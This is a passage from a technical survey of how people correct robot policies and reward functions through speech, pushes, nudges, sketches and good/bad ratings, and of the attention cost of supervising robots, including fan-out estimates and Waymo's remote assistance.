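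Two user studies tested QuickLAP with real speech. In a pilot, 12 expert users corrected a robot arm with a hand controller while talking, and both versions that used language beat physical corrections alone. In the main study, 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. Average error was 0.46 with QuickLAP, about a fifth lower than with steering alone (0.58, p = .040) or language alone (0.57, p = .015). This reduction was much smaller than in simulation. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any feature the car was tracking.

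The non-experts ranked QuickLAP above both alternatives. They also rated it more understandable than steering alone (3.83 against 2.03 on a seven-point scale) and more collaborative. They did not find it significantly easier to use, perhaps because they had to steer and talk at once. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the formula's weighting prevented the incorrect update that steering alone would typically have caused.

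QuickLAP can adjust only the features its designers listed, while FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, can edit the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot carrying coffee whose user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover all electronics and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

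In seven simple navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. FLEX scored 0.99 when a problem needed all three kinds of edit, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and 0.83 for one that could only remove them. Twelve participants who typed corrections for a simulated arm rated FLEX significantly better than both alternatives at understanding their intent, but not significantly easier to use.

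The researchers in this study told participants which preference to teach, as Abi Nader and colleagues did in theirs. This makes the results easy to score but doesn't show how well either system would learn people's own preferences. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for keeping coffee away from laptops but fails for unusual personal preferences. FLEX also ignores degree, so "stay even further away" does not increase the weight on a feature it already has.

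### Adjusting the movement without retraining

Sometimes the robot has the right goal and only reaches a few centimetres short. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, correct such errors without retraining or a reward function. Their system, CorrectVLA, has a person watch one failed attempt and write a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts an axis (vertical), a direction (down), a size ("more") and a time window. The system then adds a small push to the VLA's own actions:

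corrected action = policy's action + w × φ(t)

The wording of the correction sets the size of the push, w. "More" means 0.5 to 0.8 of the largest step the controller allows, while "slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5. The function φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the window, so the push fades in and out. After the window, the policy continues alone from the new position. The system applies the same push in later attempts at the task.

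Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot, which made its VLA miss many grasps. In each of two conditions with familiar objects, the robot succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts. With one corrective sentence for each failing run of ten attempts, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, corrections raised successes from 2 to 24 of 30. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary users would judge the size and timing of a correction.

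A stored correction can also make the robot fail when it would have succeeded without it. In a simulated microwave task, replaying one correction on all 50 attempts fixed 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures. In the main simulation tests, the system avoided this problem by retrying only failed attempts. It recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues did not test retries without a correction, so some of these recoveries may be due to chance.

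CorrectVLA learns nothing from the sentence, so a new task or another change to the workspace needs a new sentence. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, by contrast, a language model writes a program to control the robot, revises it after each correction and saves what it learned in a library for later tasks. Six participants first taught a robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then to stand a box upright on a shelf. The second task needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial with an empty library, but 0.83 with the library from the first task. The study is small and the tasks are alike, but it suggests that a verbal correction can save effort later.

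The same project compared corrections from a human expert with those from an AI model that could see the scene. Across eight tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts after human corrections and 38% after the model's. Kwon and colleagues found a wider gap, with GPT-5 mini recovering no failures despite having the same videos and up to ten tries. They suggest that people are better at judging how large a miss was and when it happened. But newer models with better information can do more. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a table comparing the robot's commanded movements with its actual ones. In simulation, once the policy had learned to follow the model's feedback, the model estimated a constant drift well enough to raise success from 9% to 87%.

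### When words do not work

Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLAs on unfamiliar instructions and found that the robot reached slightly too far or not far enough in only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions. A small correction can't help when the policy has no plan for the rest of the task. Shirt folding and box stacking succeeded 0 of 30 times on the real robot, with or without a correction, because the policy could complete at most one step. Giving a new instruction also fails if the robot lacks the skill. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of asking a robot that can only pick up and place objects to pour from a cup.

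In the study by Kwon and colleagues, about half of the failing instructions involved a misunderstood spatial reference. When told to take "the middle bowl", the VLA took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row on the table. Zhang and colleagues' policy also struggled with requests that only implied the task, such as a remark that the stove should be on instead of a command to switch it on. It succeeded only 51% of the time with reworded requests. Having an AI model rewrite indirect requests as plain commands raised the success rate to 73%.

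Timing is another difficulty, because the robot keeps moving while a person notices a mistake and finds the words. QuickLAP takes about one second to capture the audio, one to two seconds to transcribe it, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of two language model requests. The total is roughly three to six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 40 to 80 metres. The driver therefore has to deal with immediate danger by hand, while the spoken correction affects what the car does afterwards. *Yell At Your Robot* and OLAF avoid the problem by stopping the robot first, and CorrectVLA has the person write the time into the correction.

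A policy may also respond to a correction regardless of the correction's meaning. Zhang and colleagues added a drift to a simulated robot's movements and put feedback such as "push right, slightly" into the policy's instruction. Success fell from 42% to 16%. Feedback describing the opposite drift changed the movement in the same way, so the policy was reacting to the extra text, not its meaning. The researchers then trained the part of the policy that generates movements to take feedback as a separate input from the instruction. They paired the same scene with different feedback and different target movements, so the policy could not infer the target movement from the scene alone. Success under drift rose to 84%.

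### Deciding when to keep the original instruction

An accurate, well-formed instruction for the next step can still make a particular VLA perform worse. Jeong and colleagues trained a language model to watch a robot and give a VLA new instructions during a task. They first trained it on descriptions of what robots were doing in videos. The model's instructions then helped in the training scenes, but in new scenes they led to less success than the ones it gave before this training.

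The researchers therefore tested the instructions on the VLA. For each task, they generated 16 variations on a sequence of instructions, ran them and trained the language model on the most successful. They also measured how much each sequence helped:

improvement = success rate with the new instructions − success rate with the original instruction

A second predictor learned to estimate this improvement from the first camera image and the task. If the estimate is too low, the VLA keeps its original instruction.

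Because the predictor can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, Jeong and colleagues set a safer threshold than zero. They collected new cases, picked out those where the new instructions had lowered success, and placed the threshold so that only 10% of these harmful cases scored above it and would still get through. This method, a form of conformal prediction, limits the rate of harmful steering to about 10% as long as future scenes resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

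With the stricter threshold, the system steered in 9.3% of the simulated cases where steering was harmful, down from 38.9% with the threshold at zero. On a real arm, the rate fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. The system still steered in 67.8% of the simulated cases where steering was helpful, compared with 70.2% at zero. Overall success in simulation was 70.9% when the system always steered, 75.0% with the threshold at zero and 76.0% with the stricter one, so most of the improvement came from allowing the system not to steer.

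These instructions came from a model, which is unaffected when the robot ignores them. A person who says "lower" and sees no change will probably repeat the instruction or reach for the robot's arm. If a robot applied the same test to its owner's corrections, it would at least need to tell the owner when it was not following one.

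## Pushing, nudging and rating the robot

A person can push the arm without using a controller or words, and the robot carries on with the task. A conventional arm yields to the push and then springs back to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that this wastes the information in the push. The robot had planned the best path it could under its current reward function, so if someone makes the effort to push it off that path, the reward function is probably wrong.

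### How a push changes the reward function

A push moves the arm at one moment, but the reward function scores whole paths, so the robot first estimates the path the person had in mind. It shifts the pushed point on its planned path in the direction of the force and smoothly bends the rest of the path to follow, keeping the start and the goal in place.

It then looks for weights that would explain why someone preferred the pushed path. Under the noisy-choice model, the pushed path is more likely the further its reward exceeds that of the planned path. After an approximation, the best estimate of a single weight θ is the value that maximises

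θ × (Φ pushed − Φ planned) − (θ − old θ)² ÷ 2α

Here Φ is the value of the feature along each path. The first term favours weights under which the pushed path scores well. The second keeps the new weight near the old one, and α sets how far a push can move it. (The person's effort also enters the model, but it doesn't depend on θ and drops out.) At the maximum the slope is zero, so Φ pushed − Φ planned = (θ − old θ) ÷ α, which rearranges to

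new weight = old weight + α × (Φ pushed − Φ planned)

Suppose the feature is the mug's average closeness to the table, which is 0 at a height of 50 cm and 1 at the tabletop. The robot starts with a weight of 0 and carries the mug at 40 cm, while its owner wants 30 cm. The robot also prefers a direct path, so each 0.1 added to the weight lowers the planned height by only 2.5 cm. With α = 1, three pushes have these effects:

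| Push | Planned height | Pushed to | Change in closeness | New weight | New planned height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 cm | 30 cm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 35 cm |
| 2 | 35 cm | 30 cm | 0.10 | 0.30 | 32.5 cm |
| 3 | 32.5 cm | 30 cm | 0.05 | 0.35 | 31.25 cm |

Each push closes half of the remaining gap. With α = 2 the first push would close all of it. With α = 4 the robot would drop to 20 cm, return to 40 cm when the owner pushed it back up to 30 cm, and keep alternating between 20 and 40 cm with each further correction.

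Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact than an arm that sprang back, and its path was closer to the intended one. Participants rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find it more predictable. One said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

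The conditions favoured the method. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, the researchers showed them the path to aim for, and the robot had only one weight to learn in each task.

### Which part of the push the person meant

When there are several features, the same rule updates every weight at once, so a push that accidentally tilts the mug also changes the weight on uprightness. Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by assuming that a person means to change one feature at a time. If a push raises closeness to the table by 0.20 and lowers uprightness by 0.08, the robot updates only the weight on closeness, because that feature changed most.

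They compared the two rules in simulation, using a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person corrected the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one. The rules performed identically when the pushes were perfectly accurate. The one-feature rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one, because the robot then learns only the accidental change. It also treats each push as separate evidence, although a person may need two or three pushes to communicate one correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* takes this into account.

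Neither rule helps if the feature the person cares about is missing from the robot's list. A push away from a hot stove will still change the mug's height a little, and the robot will learn something about height. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates the reliability parameter β for each push. If no known feature explains the push well, β comes out low and the weights barely move. The researchers tested this on pushes recorded from participants by removing features from the robot's list, and found that β fell when people had corrected a missing feature. With β fixed, the same pushes caused substantial unintended learning.

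Speech can also clarify what a push meant, as in QuickLAP. People can also correct a robot by changing the scene instead of the robot's movement. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the system replays a fixed movement in virtual or augmented reality while the person moves objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person drags a laptop out from under the arm's path, the arm's speed and posture stay the same, so the person must have objected to the arm passing over the laptop.

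Ngui and colleagues tested this by having the robot avoid a laptop with a cup next to it. None of their four models learned from corrections to the robot that the laptop was what mattered, but one learned a preference close to the true one from edits to the scene. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it isn't known whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop instead of the arm.

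### Nudging a policy that has no reward function

Many recent policies turn random noise into a movement over several steps. They have no list of features to reweight, so a correction has to change those steps. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for near misses, where the gripper arrives almost in the right place. The person holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and moves their hand slightly. The system adds a scaled and smoothed version of that movement to the policy's action, and the addition fades once the person releases the button.

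The corrected runs train a small add-on of about 10,000 parameters, while the original network stays frozen. At each step from noise to movement, the add-on learns to steer towards the corrected action:

target velocity = (corrected action − current value) ÷ remaining time

For example, if the value for the gripper's height is 0.40 halfway through and the corrected value is 0.50, the remaining change is 0.10. With half a unit of time left, the target velocity is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2. A second small network, the gate, activates the add-on in situations like the ones people corrected. Elsewhere, the original policy runs alone.

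Welte and colleagues tested this on four tasks: placing a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part into an angle grinder. In each task they chose four situations where the policy usually failed and collected ten corrected runs for each. They also retrained the whole policy on the same data for comparison.

| | Original policy | FlowCorrect | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in the corrected situations | 4 of 160 | 134 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
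| Success across 30 ordinary starting positions | 49.8% | 65.0% | 57.5% |
| Average training time | – | 30 minutes | 53 minutes |

FlowCorrect reports the first result as an 80% success rate on cases that had failed, but the counts come to 84%. People had corrected the robot in these same situations, so the second row is the better guide to how far the corrections generalise. The gate accounts for much of FlowCorrect's advantage there, since success fell to 54.2% without it. The data was not especially sparse, since each task had 40 corrected runs, five times the number of demonstrations used to train the original policy, although each run needed only brief nudges.

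When two nearby positions needed corrections in different directions, FlowCorrect succeeded in only three of ten attempts at one of them, because the gate could not separate the two. It succeeded in only two of ten attempts with a cup shorter than any the policy had encountered. Full retraining succeeded every time in both cases.

Some systems record only the direction of a nudge, and the targets they store from it can go out of date. Suppose a gripper closes 10 cm too high, the person nudges it down, and the system stores a target 2 cm lower, at 8 cm. Once the policy has improved and the gripper closes only 3 cm too high, training on the stored target would pull it back up. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a nudge as marking out a set of acceptable actions, here those in the downward direction. The old nudge then remains consistent with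 the improved policy, and later corrections narrow the set. In the paper's experiments, this made learning much more robust to noisy and partial corrections than copying exact targets, and it remained competitive when corrections were accurate.

### Drawing the correction

A nudge still requires a tracked controller. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user draw a line on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction such as "left". A small VLA turns this input into a draft movement. The researchers trained it on 500 recordings of a robot moving about, using each recorded movement to work out the line, point or direction a user could have given to request it.

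A line on a flat image says little about depth, grip or speed, so the robot's usual policy refines the draft. The basic version of the method mixes the draft with random noise and lets the policy turn the mixture into a movement:

starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

At γ = 0 the robot executes the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 it ignores the draft. The system raises γ with each new chunk of movement, so the robot mostly follows the user's line at first and gradually returns to following the policy. Even a few refining steps can change the draft abruptly, so Zou and colleagues derive part of the noise by running the policy's steps backwards from the draft, which makes the transition smoother.

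They trained three policies to put bread into a pot or either slot of a toaster, then used RoboPrompt to choose among the three destinations. The robot moved in the requested direction after at least 97% of interventions. Average task progress rose for every policy and target, but only to 52–90%, so a robot that follows a line correctly can still mishandle the bread.

The steered runs can also serve as training data. After two or three rounds of retraining one policy on three tasks, average success rose by 15.5% and the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. Some successful runs contained jitter or long detours, so not all were worth copying. The policy made more progress on all three tasks when the researchers retrained it only on successful runs that resembled expert demonstrations and were not much longer than the demonstrations, rather than on successful runs chosen at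 random.

After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users each steered the robot through five attempts at inserting bread. They made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often, which Zou and colleagues attribute to experienced users anticipating problems. RoboPrompt steers the gripper's position and angle but cannot yet control a hand with several fingers.

### Correcting a movement before the robot makes it

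All of these corrections come after the robot has started moving, which is too late if it is about to knock over a full glass. *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets users correct the policy without a robot present. The user holds a gripper like the robot's with a phone mounted on it. The phone sends its camera view to a server that runs the policy, and within 150 milliseconds the phone shows the predicted path as a row of virtual coins over the real scene. If the path heads for the wrong block, the user records the right movement with the gripper. The server retrains the policy on an equal mix of original demonstrations and corrections, and the user can inspect the updated path within minutes.

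Fang and colleagues compared this with correcting a real robot on a block-sorting task, using 50 corrections for each method. The resulting policies scored 0.91 and 0.88 out of 1 over 20 trials each, too close to tell which was better. The clearer benefit was the time saved, since a correction took 55.7 seconds on average without the robot and 91.5 seconds with it.

The method also makes it easier to collect corrections in several places. Four users each recorded 12 corrections in a different room, and the policy's score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 in one room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in another. The researchers then compared a policy trained on these 48 corrections with one trained on 48 from a single room. The single-room policy scored higher in its own room (0.86 against 0.81) but lower in the other three (0.87 against 0.93), though the four-room policy had been trained on corrections from those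 three rooms.

Seeing the policy's current plan may also improve the corrections. In towel folding, corrections that an expert recorded after watching videos of the robot's failures lowered the policy's score from 0.73 to 0.50, while corrections guided by the live preview raised it to 0.88. In a separate study, all ten participants found the preview helpful for discovering failures, but Fang and colleagues did not test whether novices' corrections produce policies as good as experts' do.

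A predicted path shows where the gripper will go but not how hard it will squeeze. The preview can show that the robot will miss a mug's handle, but it can't reliably show that the mug will slip. The user's hand also doesn't reproduce the robot's small errors, so the corrections may not cover situations the real robot gets into.

### Good and bad buttons

Rating a robot takes even less effort, because the person only has to press one button for "good" and another for "bad". Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, taught a wheeled robot, Nexi, this way using TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Nexi turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still depending on its distance and angle to an object the trainer moved around. The buttons on a handheld remote gave +1 or −1.

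In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent must work out which of its many past actions led to a reward. TAMER avoids most of this problem by assuming that the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. If turning left will eventually lead the robot to its goal, the trainer presses "good" as it turns. The robot learns to predict the trainer's rating of each action in each situation, and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating without planning ahead.

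The rating still arrives late, because the trainer has to see the action, judge it and press the button. TAMER assumes a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, with every value equally likely. Suppose the robot switches from turning to moving forward at 9.4 seconds, and the trainer presses "good" at 10.0 seconds. The rating then refers to some moment between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. Turning fills one third of that window and moving forward fills two thirds, so TAMER divides the credit between them in those proportions.

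This correction wasn't enough on a real robot. Nexi took time to accelerate, so a new action began in the software before the trainer could see it, and some ratings went to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues set the length of each action at 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to respond. Ratings were also unreliable when the object left the range of the tracking cameras. Nexi continued to act on the object's last known position while the trainer judged Nexi by the object's actual position, until the researchers added an alarm.

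Nexi had already learned to approach the object before the researchers added the alarm. Afterwards it learned four more behaviours, including stopping at conversational distance and turning away. Training for the five behaviours differed only in the ratings and in how the trainer moved the object. The first behaviour took 27 minutes of active training and the others took less than ten minutes each, but by then the trainer had also had more practice. The trainer was Knox, so we can't tell from the experiment how well other people would do.

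A robot can learn from a rating whether its action was good, but not what would have been better. When Nexi gets −1 for turning left, it can try the three other actions in turn. An arm with seven joints has countless alternatives, and a bad rating rules out very few of them. The mug's owner could keep pressing the button the whole way to the table without telling the robot that the problem was height. TAMER's trainers also have to rate the right behaviour in each kind of situation, because a robot that doesn't plan ahead can't learn from a single "good" at the end.

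### How the robot's record affects corrections

These methods generally assume that people respond to the same mistake in the same way, whatever the robot did earlier. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and could push the arm towards the right hole. The arm headed for the right hole in 25% of trials for half of the participants, and in 75% for the other half. Its movements were either direct, exaggerated to reveal the goal early (legible) or misleading at first. The arm followed a script, but participants believed that it was learning from them.

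Wang and colleagues report that people let fewer mistakes pass with the better robot, although the researchers had expected people to trust it and let more pass. People missed 2.8% of the necessary corrections with the better robot and 11.3% with the worse one. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the trials in which the better robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. When movements were direct or legible, people stepped in earlier with the better robot. For legible movements, they did so at 13.6 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for the worse robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

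However, the published figures are inconsistent. The worse robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about five uncorrected, along with nearly all of the 16 successes. Failures should then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the paper reports 4.1%.

| | Robot right in 25% of trials | Robot right in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
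| Necessary corrections missed | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected trials, as published | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1% |
| The same, if the two groups' labels were swapped | 4% | 9% |

The last row applies each column's error rates to the other robot's mix of successes and failures, and the results are close to the published ones. The labels may therefore have been swapped during the analysis. If so, people did trust the better robot too much, as the researchers first expected, and the timing result may be reversed too. Another weakness of the timing analysis is that it treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

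Legible movement had no significant effect on how accurately people spotted failures, but with only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed an effect. People who put more effort into a correction tended to place the shape slightly more precisely, though the link was weak.

The robot's record of success and failure changed which mistakes people corrected. The update rule for pushes doesn't account for this, so the same push would change the weights by the same amount whether the robot usually succeeded or usually failed.

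## What supervising robots costs people

In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, the better robot needed correcting in only 16 of its 64 trials, but participants had to watch all 64 to know which ones. Supervising a robot therefore takes two kinds of effort. One is acting, by pushing, steering, speaking or pressing a button. The other is watching and staying ready to act, which continues even while the robot is doing well.

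### Measuring acting and watching

The intervention ratio is the share of steps or running time in which a person is in control, so it leaves out the time spent only watching. In the TIDE session, the operator was in control for less than a minute but had to watch for about 22 minutes to catch the mistakes. A policy that needed half as many corrections would halve the ratio, but the operator would still have to watch for about 22 minutes.

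Questionnaires can measure both burdens. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in afterwards, so one set of ratings covers the whole session, even if most of it was dull and a small part was frantic.

Another approach is to give the supervisor a second job and measure how well they do it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of someone who guides a robot while counting birds along the route. If a new interface lets the person count more birds without slowing the robot, it must demand less attention. Researchers often use a simpler version, in which the person presses a key whenever a light changes. Slower responses suggest that the main task takes more of their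 attention.

Researchers can also count attention switches, the times a person moves from one robot or task to another. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews evidence that frequent switching is associated with slower responses and more errors. Twenty one-second corrections spread over an hour may therefore impair performance more than one 20-second correction, even though the intervention ratio is the same.

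### What different kinds of feedback demand

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared the workload of four kinds of feedback. They recruited 144 people online. Half gave feedback on a simulated lunar lander and half on captions for photographs. In the lander task, each person did four things:

- flew the lander with four keys (showing)
- gave a video of a landing a thumbs up or thumbs down (categorising)
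- chose the better of two videos (sorting)
- marked the best part of a video with a slider (evaluating).

In both tasks, participants rated evaluating the most mentally demanding, the most frustrating and the hardest to use, and they took the longest to do it. Although showing needs far more input than a thumbs up, the lander group ranked it first, ahead of sorting and categorising. The caption group preferred categorising.

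The participants also pressed a key whenever a circle turned pink, and their reaction times did not match their ratings. In the caption task, people reacted fastest while evaluating, which they had rated the hardest. In the lander task, they reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down, although they didn't rate flying as significantly harder. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the demanding questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. Flying also occupies the hands and eyes, which could delay a key press without feeling like mental effort. A study that uses only reaction times could therefore rank the same kinds of feedback differently from one that uses only ratings.

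The results apply to the simplest version of each kind of feedback. Flying a lander with four keys is much easier than teleoperating two arms and two many-jointed hands. Koppol and colleagues count corrections as evaluating, because the person has to decide which part of a movement to change, but they only tested having people mark the best part, so the study doesn't show that pushing an arm or taking over is tiring. People also got just five questions for each kind of feedback, too few to show how they cope after several hours.

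Some signals teach a robot more than others, so a person's total effort depends on how many signals the robot needs as well as the effort each one takes. If a rating takes five seconds and a demonstration takes 40, the demonstration saves time when it replaces more than eight ratings.

### When there is too little to do

Too much work overloads a supervisor, but too little also causes problems. According to Hussein and Abbass, people with very little to do become less alert and drift "out of the loop", becoming observers who are much less able to step in when the system fails. They lose situation awareness, which is the ability to know what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as the robots' autonomy increased.

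Improving a policy can therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. If a robot fails once a day instead of once a minute, its supervisor has less reason to keep watching and may be thinking about something else when it fails.

Interruptions can be a problem for methods that assume a fixed reaction time. OLAF allows one to two seconds between a mistake and the stop button, which is plausible for someone already looking at the robot. A supervisor who has just turned back from another task first has to work out what the robot is doing, and Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to regain their understanding of a task after an interruption. The mistake may then fall outside the window that the system relabels, and the robot would learn that other actions were the mistakes.

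### How many robots one person can supervise

One way to use a supervisor's spare attention is to add more robots. Olsen and Goodrich estimate how many robots a person can handle from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The result is called fan-out:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time

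If a robot works alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, it takes up 5% of the person's attention, so the fan-out is 1 + 19 ÷ 1 = 20 robots.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A slower robot can be left alone for longer but gets less done. They also point out that interaction is mostly mental effort, which is hard to time. Someone returning to a robot has to remember what it was doing, which becomes harder with more robots, so the one minute in the example might become two.

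The figure of 20 also assumes that each robot asks for help just as the person finishes with the previous one, but real requests overlap. The table shows how long a robot would wait for its minute of help. The rows with random requests use a standard queueing model, in which working times and help times vary around averages of 19 minutes and one minute.

| Robots | When they ask for help | Average wait |
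|---|---|---|
| 20 | In perfect sequence | None |
| 10 | At random | About 40 seconds |
| 20 | At random | About 3 minutes |
| 20 | All at once | 9.5 minutes |

When 20 robots need help at random times, an average of 3.5 are stopped at any moment, compared with one in the ideal case. The person is still idle 13% of the time, because sometimes no robot needs help.

Even this model assumes that the person notices each request immediately. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) simulated one operator controlling several drones and added up the time the drones spent waiting. Some waited while the operator dealt with another drone or worked out what was going on, but most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and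 by 36% in a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions. If the same reductions applied to the 20 robots above, one person could handle about seven, or 13 if they dealt only with exceptions.

Later work also finds the formula too optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that it ignores false alarms. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If a robot can work alone for 19 minutes, a supervisor who expects trouble after five minutes will check it nearly four times as often as necessary, and one who expects trouble after an hour will leave it standing idle. In the paper's user study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

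The right number of robots per person also depends on how long a robot can safely wait. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), one remote driver for every two trucks was enough to keep the average wait below 20 minutes. That wait may be acceptable for a parked truck, but not for a robot holding a full mug over a laptop. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people guiding automated vehicles past road works, found that operators could handle several requests in parallel within limits, though they were alert and rested.

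When many robots ask for help at once, the people who answer can fall behind. This happened at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, during a power cut there in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis also blocked one another. A person may then have to free one car before another can move, which makes each request take longer.

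Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that it showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would request help less often.

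Hiring enough remote drivers for an average day would leave too few for an emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote drivers could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. If an emergency produced 147,000 requests at once, each remote driver would have almost eight vehicles to handle.

### Letting the robot ask for help

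A supervisor can look after many robots only if the robots can detect when they need help. Three early extensions of DAgger use this robot-gated handover. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and gives control to the expert when the copies disagree or when the policy's action is too far from the expert's. Because that comparison requires the expert's action, the method does little to free the expert. LazyDAgger reduces how often the supervisor must switch attention by using a stricter threshold for returning control than for requesting help. ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, and adjusts its thresholds to stay within a chosen limit on human time.

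ARMADA, a more recent system, lets several real robots work in parallel. A failure detector compares each run with successful demonstrations and calls a person when the run differs too much from them.

A detector can miss a failure or call someone when nothing is wrong. Suppose one catches 95% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Over 1,000 runs, its record depends heavily on how good the policy is:

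| Policy's failure rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless calls | Share of calls that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 45 | 32% |
| 2% | 19 | 1 | 49 | 72% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows, but with the better policy nearly three-quarters of its calls are false alarms. Each one interrupts the supervisor, who has to look at the scene and decide what to do. After a run of false alarms, the supervisor may expect the next call to be false too. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more failures.

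A failure that the robot misses matters more when nobody is watching. Under human gating, a person may still notice it. In the experiments that Olsen and Goodrich describe, users frequently stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for example because it was heading into a dead end. Robot gating spares people much of the work of watching, but it also removes this check.

### Remote assistance on public roads

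Driverless vehicles are the largest deployed example of robot-gated help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is an apparent fan-out of about 43 vehicles per agent.

The ratio is a poor measure of workload, however. Waymo's agents wait in a pool, answer a question from whichever car needs help, and return to the pool, rather than each watching a set of vehicles. The fleet also includes cars that are parked or charging. With seventy agents on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 agent hours a week for over 400,000 rides, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. These figures don't show how much of that time agents spend answering questions and how much they spend waiting.

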